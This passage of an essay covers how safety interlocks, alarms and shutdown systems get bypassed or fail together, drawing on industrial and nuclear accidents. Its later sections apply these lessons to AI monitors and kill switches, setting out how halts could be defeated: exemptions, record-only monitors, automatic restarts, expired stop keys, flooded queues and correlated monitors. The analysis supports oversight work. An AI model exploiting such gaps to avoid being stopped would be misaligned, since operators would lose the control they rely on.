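Transocean, which owned the rig and employed Williams, disputed his account. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* records that the company produced statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an April inspection report that found no gas detectors faulty or inhibited. The inspection does not contradict Williams, because the detectors can all work while the alarm they feed is set to stay silent. The crew's statements are harder to reconcile with his testimony, unless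 the alarms they heard came from another system or were set off by hand. How much warning the crew lost, if any, is uncertain. But the reason Williams reported is easy to believe, because a crew repeatedly woken by false alarms will be tired at work the next day.

### Why rare dangers make good alarms look bad

Suppose a company runs an AI agent 1,000 times a day, and a monitor halts runs that look dangerous. The monitor is good, and wrongly halts only 0.1% of harmless runs. That is one false stop a day, or about 1,100 in three years. If a real emergency comes once in three years and the monitor catches it, there are about 1,100 false stops for each real one. An engineer who assumed that every stop was false would be right 99.9% of the time. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

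The ratio is so lopsided because emergencies are rare. To have only one false stop for each real one, the monitor could wrongly halt at most about one run in 1.1 million. Ten times as many runs would produce ten false stops a day, and even if emergencies also became ten times as frequent, the ratio would stay the same.

The company might respond by raising the threshold at which the monitor acts. Suppose this cuts false stops from one a day to one a week, but the monitor now misses 30% of emergencies. The engineers would notice the benefit within days. But with one emergency every three years, the monitor would miss one only about every ten years on average. The first year would have a 90% chance of passing without a missed emergency, so anyone who reviewed the change after a year would probably call it a success. If one false stop a week then began to seem like too many, the company might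 raise the threshold again.

A higher threshold can still be the right choice. The change in this example prevents 313 false stops a year. If each costs $50 in staff time and delay, the company saves about $15,650 a year but misses an extra 0.1 emergencies. The change is worthwhile if a missed emergency costs less than about $157,000. The higher threshold may well be sensible for an agent that drafts marketing copy, but it probably isn't for one that can move customers' money.

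A complete bypass can look successful for just as long. If emergencies come once every three years on average, the chance that a bypassed safeguard won't be needed is 72% over one year and 51% over two. A team that has gone a year without trouble has therefore learned little about whether it needs the safeguard, although it may well feel that it has learned a lot.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. The shuttle kept returning safely, and the engineers came to expect damage they had once treated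 as a warning.

Vaughan argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules and did not think they were gambling with astronauts' lives. Their idea of what was normal had shifted in small steps, each of which looked reasonable given the one before.

Her explanation fits Institute in one important respect, because operators there also took a series of safe outcomes as evidence that a departure from the design was safe. But NASA's engineers had recorded the damage and reviewed it through official channels, while the bypass at Institute broke the written procedure and was never considered in the hazard review. NASA already had plenty of reviews, and therefore needed people to question what reviewers had come to accept. At Institute, telling the 2005 review team about the heater might have been enough to get it fixed.

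The explanation is also easy to apply in hindsight. Investigators look for bypasses after an accident, but they don't examine plants where operators used similar bypasses for decades without an accident. Their reports can show how a routine bypass leads to disaster, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Whether to ban bypasses

Two accounts of the Rotterdam fire differ on when bypasses are acceptable. *Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire* (Marsh, 2022), a refinery consultant's summary, says that staff should never remove a critical trip except for maintenance or testing, regardless of the inconvenience. AIChE is less strict. It says that bypasses are occasionally needed and that a timer can keep a startup bypass from lasting too long.

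Both accept bypasses for some purposes, and they differ mainly over startup. Marsh's rule is safer if the plant can start with every interlock active. If it can't, as with the residue treater at Institute, operators have to either break the rule or not run the plant, and some will break the rule. The usual objection to strict bans is that they lead operators to bypass interlocks secretly, so nobody records the bypasses or checks how long they last.

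Institute and Rotterdam both lend the objection some support, because operators at each site got around a restriction that officially remained in force. At Institute, a password was supposed to keep operators from overriding interlocks on their own, but they used their supervisors' open logins. At Rotterdam, a timer was supposed to limit each bypass to five minutes, but operators turned to switches that had no timer.

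But both plants had also left an easy way round the restriction. Supervisors could have logged out, and the refinery could have removed its old switches when it installed the timer. After the fire, the refinery made all its untimed bypass switches require a supervisor's key. Two accidents are too few to show whether strict rules usually fail, and plants where such rules worked would not appear in accident reports. Still, they suggest that when a plant restricts bypasses, managers also have to close the unofficial routes, and operators need a workable way to do the job that the bypass was doing. Where a bypass remains necessary, a register and a time limit at least keep it visible.

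### How AI safeguards could go the same way

Some AI products come with a built-in bypass. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks the user for permission before it takes certain actions. The request works as an interlock because the agent can't proceed without approval. An optional setting called "dangerously skip permissions" turns these requests off. This is reasonable in an isolated test environment, where the agent can do little damage. But an engineer who gets used to working without interruptions there might start using the same setting on a computer with access to customers' data. This scenario and the AI examples that follow are inferences, not documented incidents.

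Critical work is a likely candidate for exemption from automatic halts. Suppose a monitor wrongly halts the agent that processes a company's payments, customers complain, and the company exempts that agent. The exemption covers 5% of all runs, so the company can truthfully say that its monitor covers 95%. But an agent that handles payments can do far more harm than one that summarises meetings. If the exempt runs account for half of all emergencies, the automatic halt will fail in at least half of them.

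An AI monitor can also become an inhibited trip. A cautious company might first run a new monitor in a mode that records dangerous-looking actions without stopping them, so that its engineers can count the false alarms. This is sensible, but if there are too many false alarms, the engineers may postpone letting the monitor halt runs, and after a few postponements nobody may remember that it was supposed to. The monitor would keep recording warnings without stopping anything, much as the panel that Williams described would have shown a gas leak while the general alarm stayed silent.

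Emergency overrides may be the hardest to notice afterwards. Suppose a monitor starts halting a customer-service agent by mistake overnight, and the on-call engineer exempts the agent to restore service. Unless the exemption expires automatically, someone has to remember to remove it. The engineer may move to another team before doing so, and nothing in the agent's behavior shows that the exemption is still in place.

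Automatic restarts could defeat a safety halt that nobody has disabled. Companies often set software to restart when it crashes, which is useful for ordinary faults. If the restart program treats a safety halt as a crash, it will start the agent again within seconds. The team at Rotterdam had to decide to restart a furnace without finding out why it had stopped, but this program would do the same thing every time without anyone making a decision.

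If a company keeps all its software exemptions in one place, an engineer can list them in a few seconds, which is one advantage over the refinery's manual switches. But the list shows only that an exemption exists, so someone still has to check whether the reason for it holds. The agent in the two-in-the-morning example may have been able only to draft replies when the engineer exempted it. A year later the company might give it a more capable model and the power to issue refunds, and the old exemption would still apply.

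## Parts that stick, expire or fail together

An engineer can find a forgotten exemption by reading a list, but no list shows that a latch has stuck or a digital key has expired, because nobody introduced those faults deliberately. The usual protection is a second safeguard, which helps only if the two do not fail for the same reason. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, two circuit breakers were supposed to shut down a reactor, and both stuck twice in little more than two days.

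### How the Salem breakers worked

A reactor's control rods absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. At Salem Unit 1, electromagnetic latches held the rods above the core, and the current for those latches passed through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the current stopped and the rods fell into the core.

Strong springs push a breaker's contacts apart, and a latch holds them together until something lifts a small part called the trip bar. In *Salem Restart Evaluation*, Dircks (1983) told the heads of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that two devices could lift it. In the first, the undervoltage attachment, a current through an electromagnet held a lever back against a spring while the reactor ran. The protection logic triggered a shutdown by cutting that current, which let the spring move the lever. The lever then lifted the trip bar, and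 the breaker opened. The second device, the shunt trip, had an electromagnet that carried no current until someone ordered a shutdown, and then it pulled the latch free.

An automatic shutdown signal went only to the undervoltage attachments. A manual signal from the control room went to both devices.

The undervoltage attachment is fail-safe against a loss of power, since a dead cable opens the breaker. But its magnet stays on for months, so designers have to limit the device's force to keep the magnet from overheating. The shunt trip needs power to act, but its magnet is on only for a moment, so it can pull harder. The plant's safety analysis credited only the undervoltage attachment, the weaker of the two.

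### The failure nobody noticed

On the evening of 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was at 20% power and increasing after refuelling. When operators tried to move some electrical equipment to another supply, part of it lost power, including a coolant pump, the normal lighting and the controls of the pump that fed water to the steam generators. The water level in the generators began to fall, and the supervisor ordered a manual shutdown. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the operator pulled the handle off the switch by mistake and had to put it back before he could use it.

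At about the same time, low water in one steam generator set off the automatic trip, but neither breaker opened. The manual signal came 3.6 seconds after the automatic one (NRC, 1983), and the shunt trips opened both breakers. To the people in the control room, the protection system seemed to have worked.

Plant staff reviewed the shutdown the next day, using a computer printout that listed each event with its time. They checked the order of events, which looked right because the automatic signal came before the breakers opened. No procedure required staff to check the interval between the signal and the opening, although a breaker of this type should open in a fraction of a second. The assistant general manager approved a restart.

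At 12:21 a.m. on 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, low water set off the trip again. Both breakers stuck again, and this time the operators had not already begun shutting the reactor down. They did so about 25 seconds later. (NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day, gives 30 seconds.) An alarm showed that the protection system had sent a trip signal, but the operators neither understood nor trusted it, so they first checked other instruments to decide whether the reactor needed to stop. Their distrust had some basis, since tests in March showed that a signal shorter than a hundredth of a second could light the alarm without completing a trip.

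The operators took about half an hour to realise that the automatic system had failed. Nobody noticed the earlier failure until 26 February, when NRC staff asked questions and plant staff reread the first printout. *Bulletin 83-01* had left open whether the 22 February shutdown was manual or automatic. The two events made Salem the first US commercial nuclear plant to fail to shut down automatically on a valid signal, according to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* (1983).

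The operators' prompt action on 22 February protected the reactor but also concealed the fault. When a backup works, people see a successful shutdown and don't learn that the main safeguard failed unless somebody checks which of the two triggered it.

Neither event was dangerous in itself, because the reactor was at low power. At full power, with a complete loss of water to the steam generators and the turbine still running, the operators would have had about a minute and a half to shut the reactor down. After that, the pressure could pass 3,200 pounds per square inch, and valves needed for emergency cooling might deform. A later risk analysis, NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, estimated the chance of core damage from the two events together at 0.0046, or about one in 220. The analysts assumed that operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand one time in ten, the same figure HSE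 typically uses. They also used a general model that did not account for the low power, so their estimate is probably too high.

### Friction, wear and lost evidence

Everyone agreed that the undervoltage attachments had stuck, but they disagreed about the cause. The plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, blamed a lack of lubrication. Westinghouse, which made the breakers, examined one attachment and found no excessive wear. It said friction, dirt, bent parts or incorrect adjustment could each explain the failure, and classed all four as maintenance problems. NRC staff and their contractor, the Franklin Research Center, concluded that the main cause was excessive wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. They also found that the latch surfaces were rough. Westinghouse had made Salem's parts before 1973, when it began smoothing these surfaces by hand.

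The explanations overlap, since a dry latch wears faster, but the remedies differ. Fresh lubricant can free a dry latch, while a worn one needs replacing.

Investigators could not settle the question because the evidence had changed. Soon after the second failure, technicians lubricated all but one of the failed attachments, and the lubricated ones then worked every time. Someone damaged the remaining one before Franklin could inspect it. Westinghouse acknowledged that this handling would have hidden a friction fault in the attachment it examined. The NRC allowed the plant to restart with new attachments, but one commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wrote that he did not share his colleagues' confidence that they had found the underlying causes.

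Whichever of these accounts is right, the breakers had been poorly maintained. The manufacturer's manuals recommended regular maintenance, but the plant did none on these breakers from their installation in 1976 until January 1983. On 6 January, a breaker on the neighbouring Unit 2 failed to open, and the other breaker shut that reactor down. A crew supervised by a Westinghouse representative then cleaned and lubricated breakers on Unit 1. Franklin first reported that the crew had used one lubricant on the Unit 1 attachments, but the Westinghouse technician's report covered only one breaker and named a different lubricant, for which Franklin could find no supplier.

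The crew's work order described the job as unrelated to safety, so the plant's quality department never reviewed it. Staff were supposed to look up the classification in a master equipment list. The list left out the reactor trip breakers, so the person filling in the order should have asked the engineering department, but he did not. Other work orders for the breakers had the right classification. Buyers at the plant had also misclassified a spare breaker in 1981, and later orders for parts repeated the error. The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000 for these and other violations.

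The wrong label may have mattered less than the fine suggests. The plant did not have Westinghouse's current advice on lubricating these devices, so a quality inspector could not have checked the work against it.

### What the tests could not show

Each month the plant's staff tested one of the two breakers by opening it through its undervoltage attachment, so each attachment was tested every two months. They also opened the breakers every week through the shunt trip. This showed that the breakers could open, but it could not reveal a stuck undervoltage attachment, because the shunt trip was what opened them.

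The exercise may even have done harm. NRC staff listed operating the breakers more often than the designers intended among the likely contributors, and thought that repeated openings had nicked the latches. But an NRC analysis attributed the January failure of the same type of device on Unit 2 to dirt or corrosion that had built up because the breaker moved too rarely to clean itself.

Both Unit 1 breakers had opened correctly during real trips on 20 February, two days before the first double failure. A broken wire fails every test, but a latch with too much friction may work on one trip and fail on another. The formula λT/2 assumes that a fault, once present, stays until a test finds it, but a test can miss an intermittent fault even when it covers the right part.

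The same pattern appeared at other plants. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-18* (1983), in March 1983 a breaker at Arkansas Nuclear One passed a test that the NRC had requested because of Salem, then failed a few days later. Another breaker there had once failed and then passed ten tests in a row. Franklin advised rejecting any of Salem's new attachments that failed even once, however many tests it passed afterward.

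Timing a breaker can reveal faults that a test of whether it opens would miss. At Maine Yankee, three of eight breakers took between 1.9 and 10.3 seconds to open, when breakers of that type should take less than a tenth of a second. General Electric, which made the breakers, reported that some lubricants turned sticky after about 100 months, so a lubricant applied to reduce friction could later increase it.

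*Bulletin 83-01* counts four other plants where single undervoltage attachments like Salem's had stuck, though the contractor's summary in NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* mentions only two other sites. One of these failures happened in 1973 at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. The second breaker worked each time, so each failure led only to a repair and a report.

Poor maintenance alone does not seem to explain the breaker failures at Salem. Of 28 plants with the same type of breaker, seven had not followed Westinghouse's maintenance advice, yet none reported a failure in the tests the NRC ordered. Although a single round of tests could easily miss an intermittent fault, the result suggests that poor maintenance made sticking more likely but not certain.

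### The price of identical parts

The earlier formula for two valves used β for the share of failures that affect both at once. The NRC's risk analysis of Salem expressed the same idea as a conditional probability. It estimated a 0.0015 chance that the first breaker fails on demand and, if it does, a 0.19 chance that the second fails too.

Both breakers therefore fail with a probability of 0.0015 × 0.19, or 0.000285, about once in 3,500 demands. If they failed independently, the probability would be 0.0015 × 0.0015, about once in 440,000 demands. The second breaker cuts the risk about fivefold, whereas an independent one would cut it more than 600-fold. The two Salem breakers had the same design, age and maintenance history, and stood in the same room.

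Before 1983, NRC staff estimated the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down at about 3 in 100,000 per demand. If demands were independent, the chance of two failures in a row would be roughly one in a billion. The two failures at Salem were hardly independent, because nobody had repaired the breakers after the first. The second failure is therefore better evidence of how long a stuck pair can stay in service than of how often breakers stick.

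New parts and good maintenance do not remove the problem. In July 1991, an undervoltage attachment at Salem Unit 1 opened its breaker too slowly in a monthly test, and on the second attempt the breaker stayed closed. Tests showed the plant had maintained the breaker properly. NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-09* (1993) attributes the failure to a batch of latches that a subcontractor had failed to polish. Westinghouse had supplied attachments with those latches to several utilities, so safety systems at different sites had the same latent defect through no fault of local technicians.

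In July 1983 the NRC required plants of Salem's type to send the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well, according to its *Issue 75*. The two devices work on opposite principles, so a fault in one is less likely to affect the other.

### No room for the water at Browns Ferry

Two safeguards can each be in working order and still fail together because both depend on something else. At Browns Ferry Unit 3, a nuclear reactor in Alabama, high-pressure water drives each of the 185 control rods up into the core with a piston. The piston pushes the water on its far side into a set of pipes called the scram discharge volume (a "scram" is an emergency shutdown of a reactor), which must be nearly empty beforehand. One set of pipes serves the east half of the reactor and another serves the west half.

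On 28 June 1980, operators began a routine shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The valves opened and the control rods on the west side went in, but 76 rods on the east side stopped partway, according to the NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 80-17* (1980). The operators needed four attempts over 14 minutes to insert them all.

Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, concluded from the timing that the east pipes already held a lot of water. After earlier shutdowns, water had taken 42 to 54 seconds to reach the upper level switches in the tank below the pipes, but this time it took 19. Between the first three attempts, the pipes had 93 and then 53 seconds to drain, enough to free about 18 gallons and then 10. The rods moved about as far as that much space would allow. By the same reasoning, the east pipes had only about 40 gallons free at the start, out of roughly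 300.

The level switches should have shut the reactor down before the pipes filled. But they were in a tank on the west side, and the east pipes drained into it through 150 feet of narrow, almost level pipe. The tank could empty faster than the water arrived, so it could stay nearly dry while the east pipes filled. The switches worked, but they were in the wrong place to detect this. Judging from the layout, a test that poured water into the tank would have found no fault in them.

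Lanik also found that one blockage in the west side's vent or drain could fill both sets of pipes and disable every rod in the reactor. *Failure of Control Rods to Insert During a Scram at a BWR* (NRC, 1980) identified another shared weakness, the compressed air that held the outlet valves shut. If the air pressure fell slowly, the valves could open slightly without moving the rods, and leaking water might fill the pipes within minutes. The valves were fail-safe against a sudden loss of air, but a partial loss could fill the space in the pipes that a shutdown needed.

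Nobody established why the water was there. The best estimate in NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 80-17 Supplement No. 1* (1980) was a blockage in the vents or drains. Lanik could not confirm this, because the force of the first attempt, or the inspections afterwards, might have cleared it. NRC inspectors spent about 300 hours on the case and found no violation, so the plant had apparently followed the rules even though its shutdown system only partly worked.

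### The blowout preventer on Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer stood on the seabed, where it was hard to inspect. Its last-resort device was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Either of two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could close the blades automatically if the rig lost contact with the preventer.

In its 2014 report on the preventer, the CSB found wiring and battery faults in both pods. In the blue pod, a wiring fault had drained a battery, so the pod could not act. In the yellow pod, someone had wired one of the two coils on a critical valve backwards. If both coils had received power, their magnetic fields would have cancelled out and the valve would not have moved. But a battery in this pod had also failed, so only one coil received power, and the valve probably opened. Replacing that battery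 without correcting the wiring would have disabled the pod.

The blades then closed on a pipe that was no longer centered in the well. The CSB concluded that high pressure inside the pipe had made it buckle, so the blades punctured it instead of cutting it cleanly. Both pods controlled this same pair of blades, so a third pod would have made no difference.

Investigators disagreed about when the blades closed. The CSB concluded that they closed on the night of the explosion, which would mean that the automatic system worked but the blades could not handle a bent pipe. Det Norske Veritas, the engineering firm that examined the recovered preventer for the federal government, concluded that they most likely closed two days later, when an underwater vehicle triggered them. In that case, the automatic system failed as well. The firm also explained the buckling differently, by saying that escaping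 oil and gas had pushed the pipe upwards. On either account, the wiring faults had persisted through routine tests.

### When the network carries its own repair tools

Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours on 4 October 2021. No AI system was involved, but the outage shows how computing safeguards can fail together. Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, explained the outage in a post the next day.

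During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command to check the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres from one another. An audit tool, in effect an interlock, should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's address servers, which direct other computers to its services, were set to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one location has a fault, because traffic goes to the others. On 4 October every location lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew and nobody could reach them, even though they were still running.

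The engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools had stopped working because the address servers were unavailable. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down. The company had rehearsed large failures, but never the loss of this whole network.

These engineers were trying to restore a system, whereas an AI operator would be trying to halt one. But a remote halt needs much the same things: a network, an address, a login and a tool that works. If a company's AI agents ran inside data centres that had lost their outside connections, the agents might carry on working there while the stop command could not get in. (This and the AI examples below are inferences, not documented incidents.)

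The danger is greater when the agent can affect the service that the stop command depends on. Suppose a company has an agent manage its network settings, and the agent cuts off the control room through an ordinary mistake, like the one in Facebook's maintenance command. The company now needs to stop the agent, but the same mistake has blocked the stop command.

Login services create the same dependence. During an attack, a security team might correctly follow its procedure and lock every administrator account to keep the intruder out. This would also lock out the engineer whose account can stop the agents.

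### Keys that expire and commands that no longer fit

Some parts of a software shutdown mechanism expire. The stop command, for example, may need a digital key that is valid for one year. Suppose the company issues the key on day 0, tests the command every 90 days, and replaces the key only when a test fails. The command passes its test on day 360, the key expires on day 365, and the command fails its next test on day 450. Although the company never misses a test, the stop command doesn't work for 85 of the 450 days, or 19% of the time.

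A second stop command may not help if its key expires at the same time as the first command's key. This will happen if an engineer created both keys on the same afternoon with the same lifetime. Two breakers with the same maintenance history can also fail together, but with keys anyone can look up the failure date in advance. The expiry date has to be checked separately, because a test only confirms that the key works today.

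Interfaces change without such notice. A script that halts an agent sends a request in a particular format, and it stops working when the provider retires that format. Ordinary programs that use the same format also break, and their users complain within the hour, but the halt script's failure goes unreported because nobody is running it. A partial change could be worse. The provider might still accept the old request and reply "success" but no longer apply it to newer kinds of agent, and the script would then pass any test that checked only the reply. Staff at Salem similarly saw that the reactor had stopped but did not ask what had stopped it.

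A halt can also depend on free space, as inserting the rods at Browns Ferry did. If the stop command waits in the same queue as the agents' ordinary tasks, an agent that floods the queue with work will delay the command just when someone needs it. A drill run when the queue is short would miss this problem, because the command would go through in a second.

In software, it is easy to buy identical parts. A company might use two monitors for safety but build both on the same AI model, so an action that one overlooks may well get past the other. The figure of 0.19 for Salem's second breaker does not apply to AI monitors, but a company could measure its own by running both monitors on a set of simulated attacks and counting how many of the attacks missed by the first were also missed by the second. If each monitor misses 10% of all attacks, but the second misses 60% of those the first missed,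 the pair misses 6%, not the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

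## Lost documentation and lost know-how

Salem's breakers had dry and worn parts, partly because the plant had neglected the manufacturer's maintenance advice. A mechanism whose parts are all in good order can also be useless if the people who depend on it do not know what one of those parts is for.

### The padlock at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank had two protections against overfilling, according to *Buncefield*, the investigation report by the Competent Authority (two British regulators, HSE and the Environment Agency, acting jointly). The first was a gauge that displayed the fuel level in the control room and had three alarms set at successively higher levels. The second was an independent switch, set above all three alarms, that should have sounded its own alarm and closed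 the valves on the incoming pipelines.

At 3:05 a.m. the gauge on Tank 912 stuck. The displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling, and none of the three alarms could sound because they all relied on that gauge. The staff usually waited for alarms. The gauging system had only one screen, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows for other tanks.

At 5:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and the high-level switch did nothing. A white cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public saw it and alerted the staff. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but it was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next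 door was almost empty.

If the petrol rose too far, the tank's floating lid would lift a weight that hung from the switch, raising a magnet that set off the shutdown. Staff could test the switch without filling the tank by lifting a lever on the outside, which had the same effect as the rising lid. The same model could also detect a tank that was running low, and staff tested that function by pushing the lever down. On Tank 912 the lower position had no use, and the switch could not work while the lever was there. A padlock was meant to hold the lever level.

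In an earlier version of the switch, a notch held the lever in place and the padlock only added security. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, redesigned the lever in 1996 and left out the notch. After that, only the padlock kept the lever from dropping under its own weight and the weight of the parts hanging from it. TAV instructed users to relock the lever after a test, but still described the padlock as a security feature and did not explain what would happen without it.

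A contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, fitted the new switch to Tank 912 in July 2004. Its staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Nobody at the depot knew it was needed either. After periodic tests, the lever stayed in the lower position or was free to fall into it.

The test could therefore disable the switch. A technician would lift the lever, see the alarm circuit respond and record a pass, but the switch could stop working when he released the lever. More frequent tests normally make a device more dependable, but here they would only have given the lever more chances to drop. A bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that the switch passed maintenance tests while the operating staff said it did not work.

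Many other users of the switch had also taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off, until someone warned them after the explosion. The judge who sentenced the companies spoke of slackness and complacency, but even a careful technician could have left the switch disabled because he didn't know what the padlock was for.

The depot's staff knew that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top of its range and letting it settle, and sometimes called in Motherwell, which never found the cause. The defect log did not record how often the gauge stuck, and the operations manager did not know. One supervisor had asked for a second high-level switch because he no longer trusted the gauging system. As the gauge got worse, the depot depended more on the existing high-level switch, which did not work.

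The screen also had a red "stop" button that should have closed all the valves beside the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this. They could have stopped the pipeline filling Tank 912 only by telephoning another terminal or having someone use a call point on the neighbouring site. The Competent Authority thought a working button might have helped, although the valves could have taken several minutes to close. Someone would also have had to notice the spill within the 24 minutes before the explosion.

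After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the level position. This is a better remedy than a clearer manual because technicians no longer have to know why the lever matters. The court fined TAV and Motherwell £1,000 each. It fined Total UK, which ran the depot day to day, £2.6 million, including £600,000 for water pollution.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima

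A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction has stopped, so shutting it down safely also requires removing that heat. Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had two isolation condensers for this purpose. In each one, steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in a tank of water, condensed and ran back to the reactor under gravity. The water in the tank boiled off through an exhaust pipe. The condensers needed no pumps, but their valves had to be open.

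The earthquake of 11 March 2011 shut the reactor down at 2:46 p.m., and both condensers started automatically. They cooled the reactor too quickly, so the operators followed their procedures and turned both off, then ran one of them intermittently. At about 3:37 the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment, and within ten minutes Unit 1 had lost all power, including battery power.

Some of the staff did not expect the loss of power to make the condenser's valves close. The National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that when the control circuit lost its own power supply, it signaled all four valves to close, as it would if a pipe had broken. Two of the valves were inside the reactor's containment, where nobody could reach them. How far each valve closed depended on which power supply failed first. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated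 that the valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on.

The operators could not see any of this because their instruments had failed too. Chart recordings reviewed by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a US industry body, showed that the condensers were already off when the power went out, because the crew was running one intermittently and had it off at the time. According to INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), the operators were no longer sure of this amid the darkness and flooding, and initially assumed that the condenser was working.

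At about 6 p.m. some battery power returned, and lamps showed that two valves were closed. One of them was normally open, so the operators suspected that all four had shut. At 6:18 they opened the two they could control, saw steam outside, and told the site's emergency centre that the condenser was running. The steam soon stopped. The operators feared the tank had run low on water and the tubes inside might break, so at 6:25 they closed one of the valves again. The shift supervisor knew the tank held enough water for about ten hours, but he agreed to close the valve in case something else was wrong. By 6:30 the operators had concluded that the condenser was not working.

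The emergency centre, which directed the response for the whole site, did not fully understand this until about 11:50 p.m. Accounts differ on how the message was lost. According to the National Research Council, the operators did not tell the centre that they had closed the valve. INPO found that the news reached the centre's operations desk, but that the desk did not understand what it meant or pass it to senior managers. Meanwhile, the control room asked for batteries to open the valves that would lower the reactor's pressure, so that fire pumps could inject water. The centre did not act on the request for several hours, possibly because it believed the condenser was cooling the reactor. It was more worried about Unit 2, where the cooling system was in fact still running.

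Hardly anyone at the plant had seen an isolation condenser in operation. One shift supervisor with 25 years' experience told INPO that he never had, and he believed nobody had used the condenser during his career. The Unit 1 operators had trained on a simulator of Unit 4, which had a different design and no isolation condenser. Staff periodically tested whether the condenser's valves moved, but operators could not learn from these tests how much steam to expect from a working condenser. They needed to know this that evening, when they had to judge the condenser largely by its steam.

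Better knowledge might not have saved the reactor. INPO considered it unclear whether anyone could have restarted the condenser, since the valves inside the containment needed power to open. The plant's owner, TEPCO, later estimated that fuel damage began at about 6:50 p.m., only 20 minutes after the operators realised that they had no cooling. The site superintendent had ordered preparations for other ways of injecting water at about 5:10 p.m., without waiting for certainty, but the fire-pump connection was not ready until 8:50 p.m. With an accurate picture in the first hour, staff would probably have put Unit 1 ahead of Unit 2 and got the batteries there sooner, but it is doubtful that this would have been soon enough.

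### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

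The program was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter added up the shares bought or sold and stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. The move disconnected the counter from Power Peg, but Knight did not retest Power Peg, so nobody found out that the counter no longer stopped it.

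In July 2012 Knight began installing code for a new trading programme on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the flag, or on/off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. The engineers apparently knew what the flag used to do, because they planned to delete Power Peg at the same time. But a technician failed to install the new code on one of the servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

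When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. The router generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

From about 8 a.m. that day, Knight's own system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. To understand the warning, a reader would also have had to recognise the name of a function that the firm had not used for nine years.

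Once trading began, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that a huge position was building up. The screen did not show the limits for each account, so the person watching had to know them. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance on when technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders.

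In one attempt to fix it, they went back to the previous version, often a sensible response to a bad release, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This spread the fault to those servers, because orders were still arriving with the flag set, and in the old version that flag activated Power Peg.

Lost knowledge was only part of the cause, and it probably did more to prolong the incident than to start it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. A rule already required Knight to keep a written description of its risk controls, but the description was incomplete, and reviewers had to spend time filling the gaps before they could assess anything. They also disagreed about whether some reviews were meant to judge the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

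### Flags, names and lists in AI systems

Companies that run AI systems use the same kind of flags. The software engineer Tian Pan gives an invented example in *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed*. A team uses a flag to gradually release an AI feature that summarises documents. Once every user has the feature, an automatic clean-up tool proposes deleting the flag, and an engineer approves. Six weeks later, the supplier updates the model, and the feature starts inventing clauses in legal documents. The on-call engineer finds that the only way to turn it off is to prepare and release a new version of the software.

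The engineer who approved the deletion made a reasonable decision about a launch flag, but the flag was also the kill switch. Software tools often display launch flags and kill switches the same way, so Pan recommends creating a separate flag for each purpose, with a name that makes the purpose clear, and exempting the kill switch from clean-ups. His proposed emergency instructions begin with the exact name of the control, the effect of each setting and the people who may use it.

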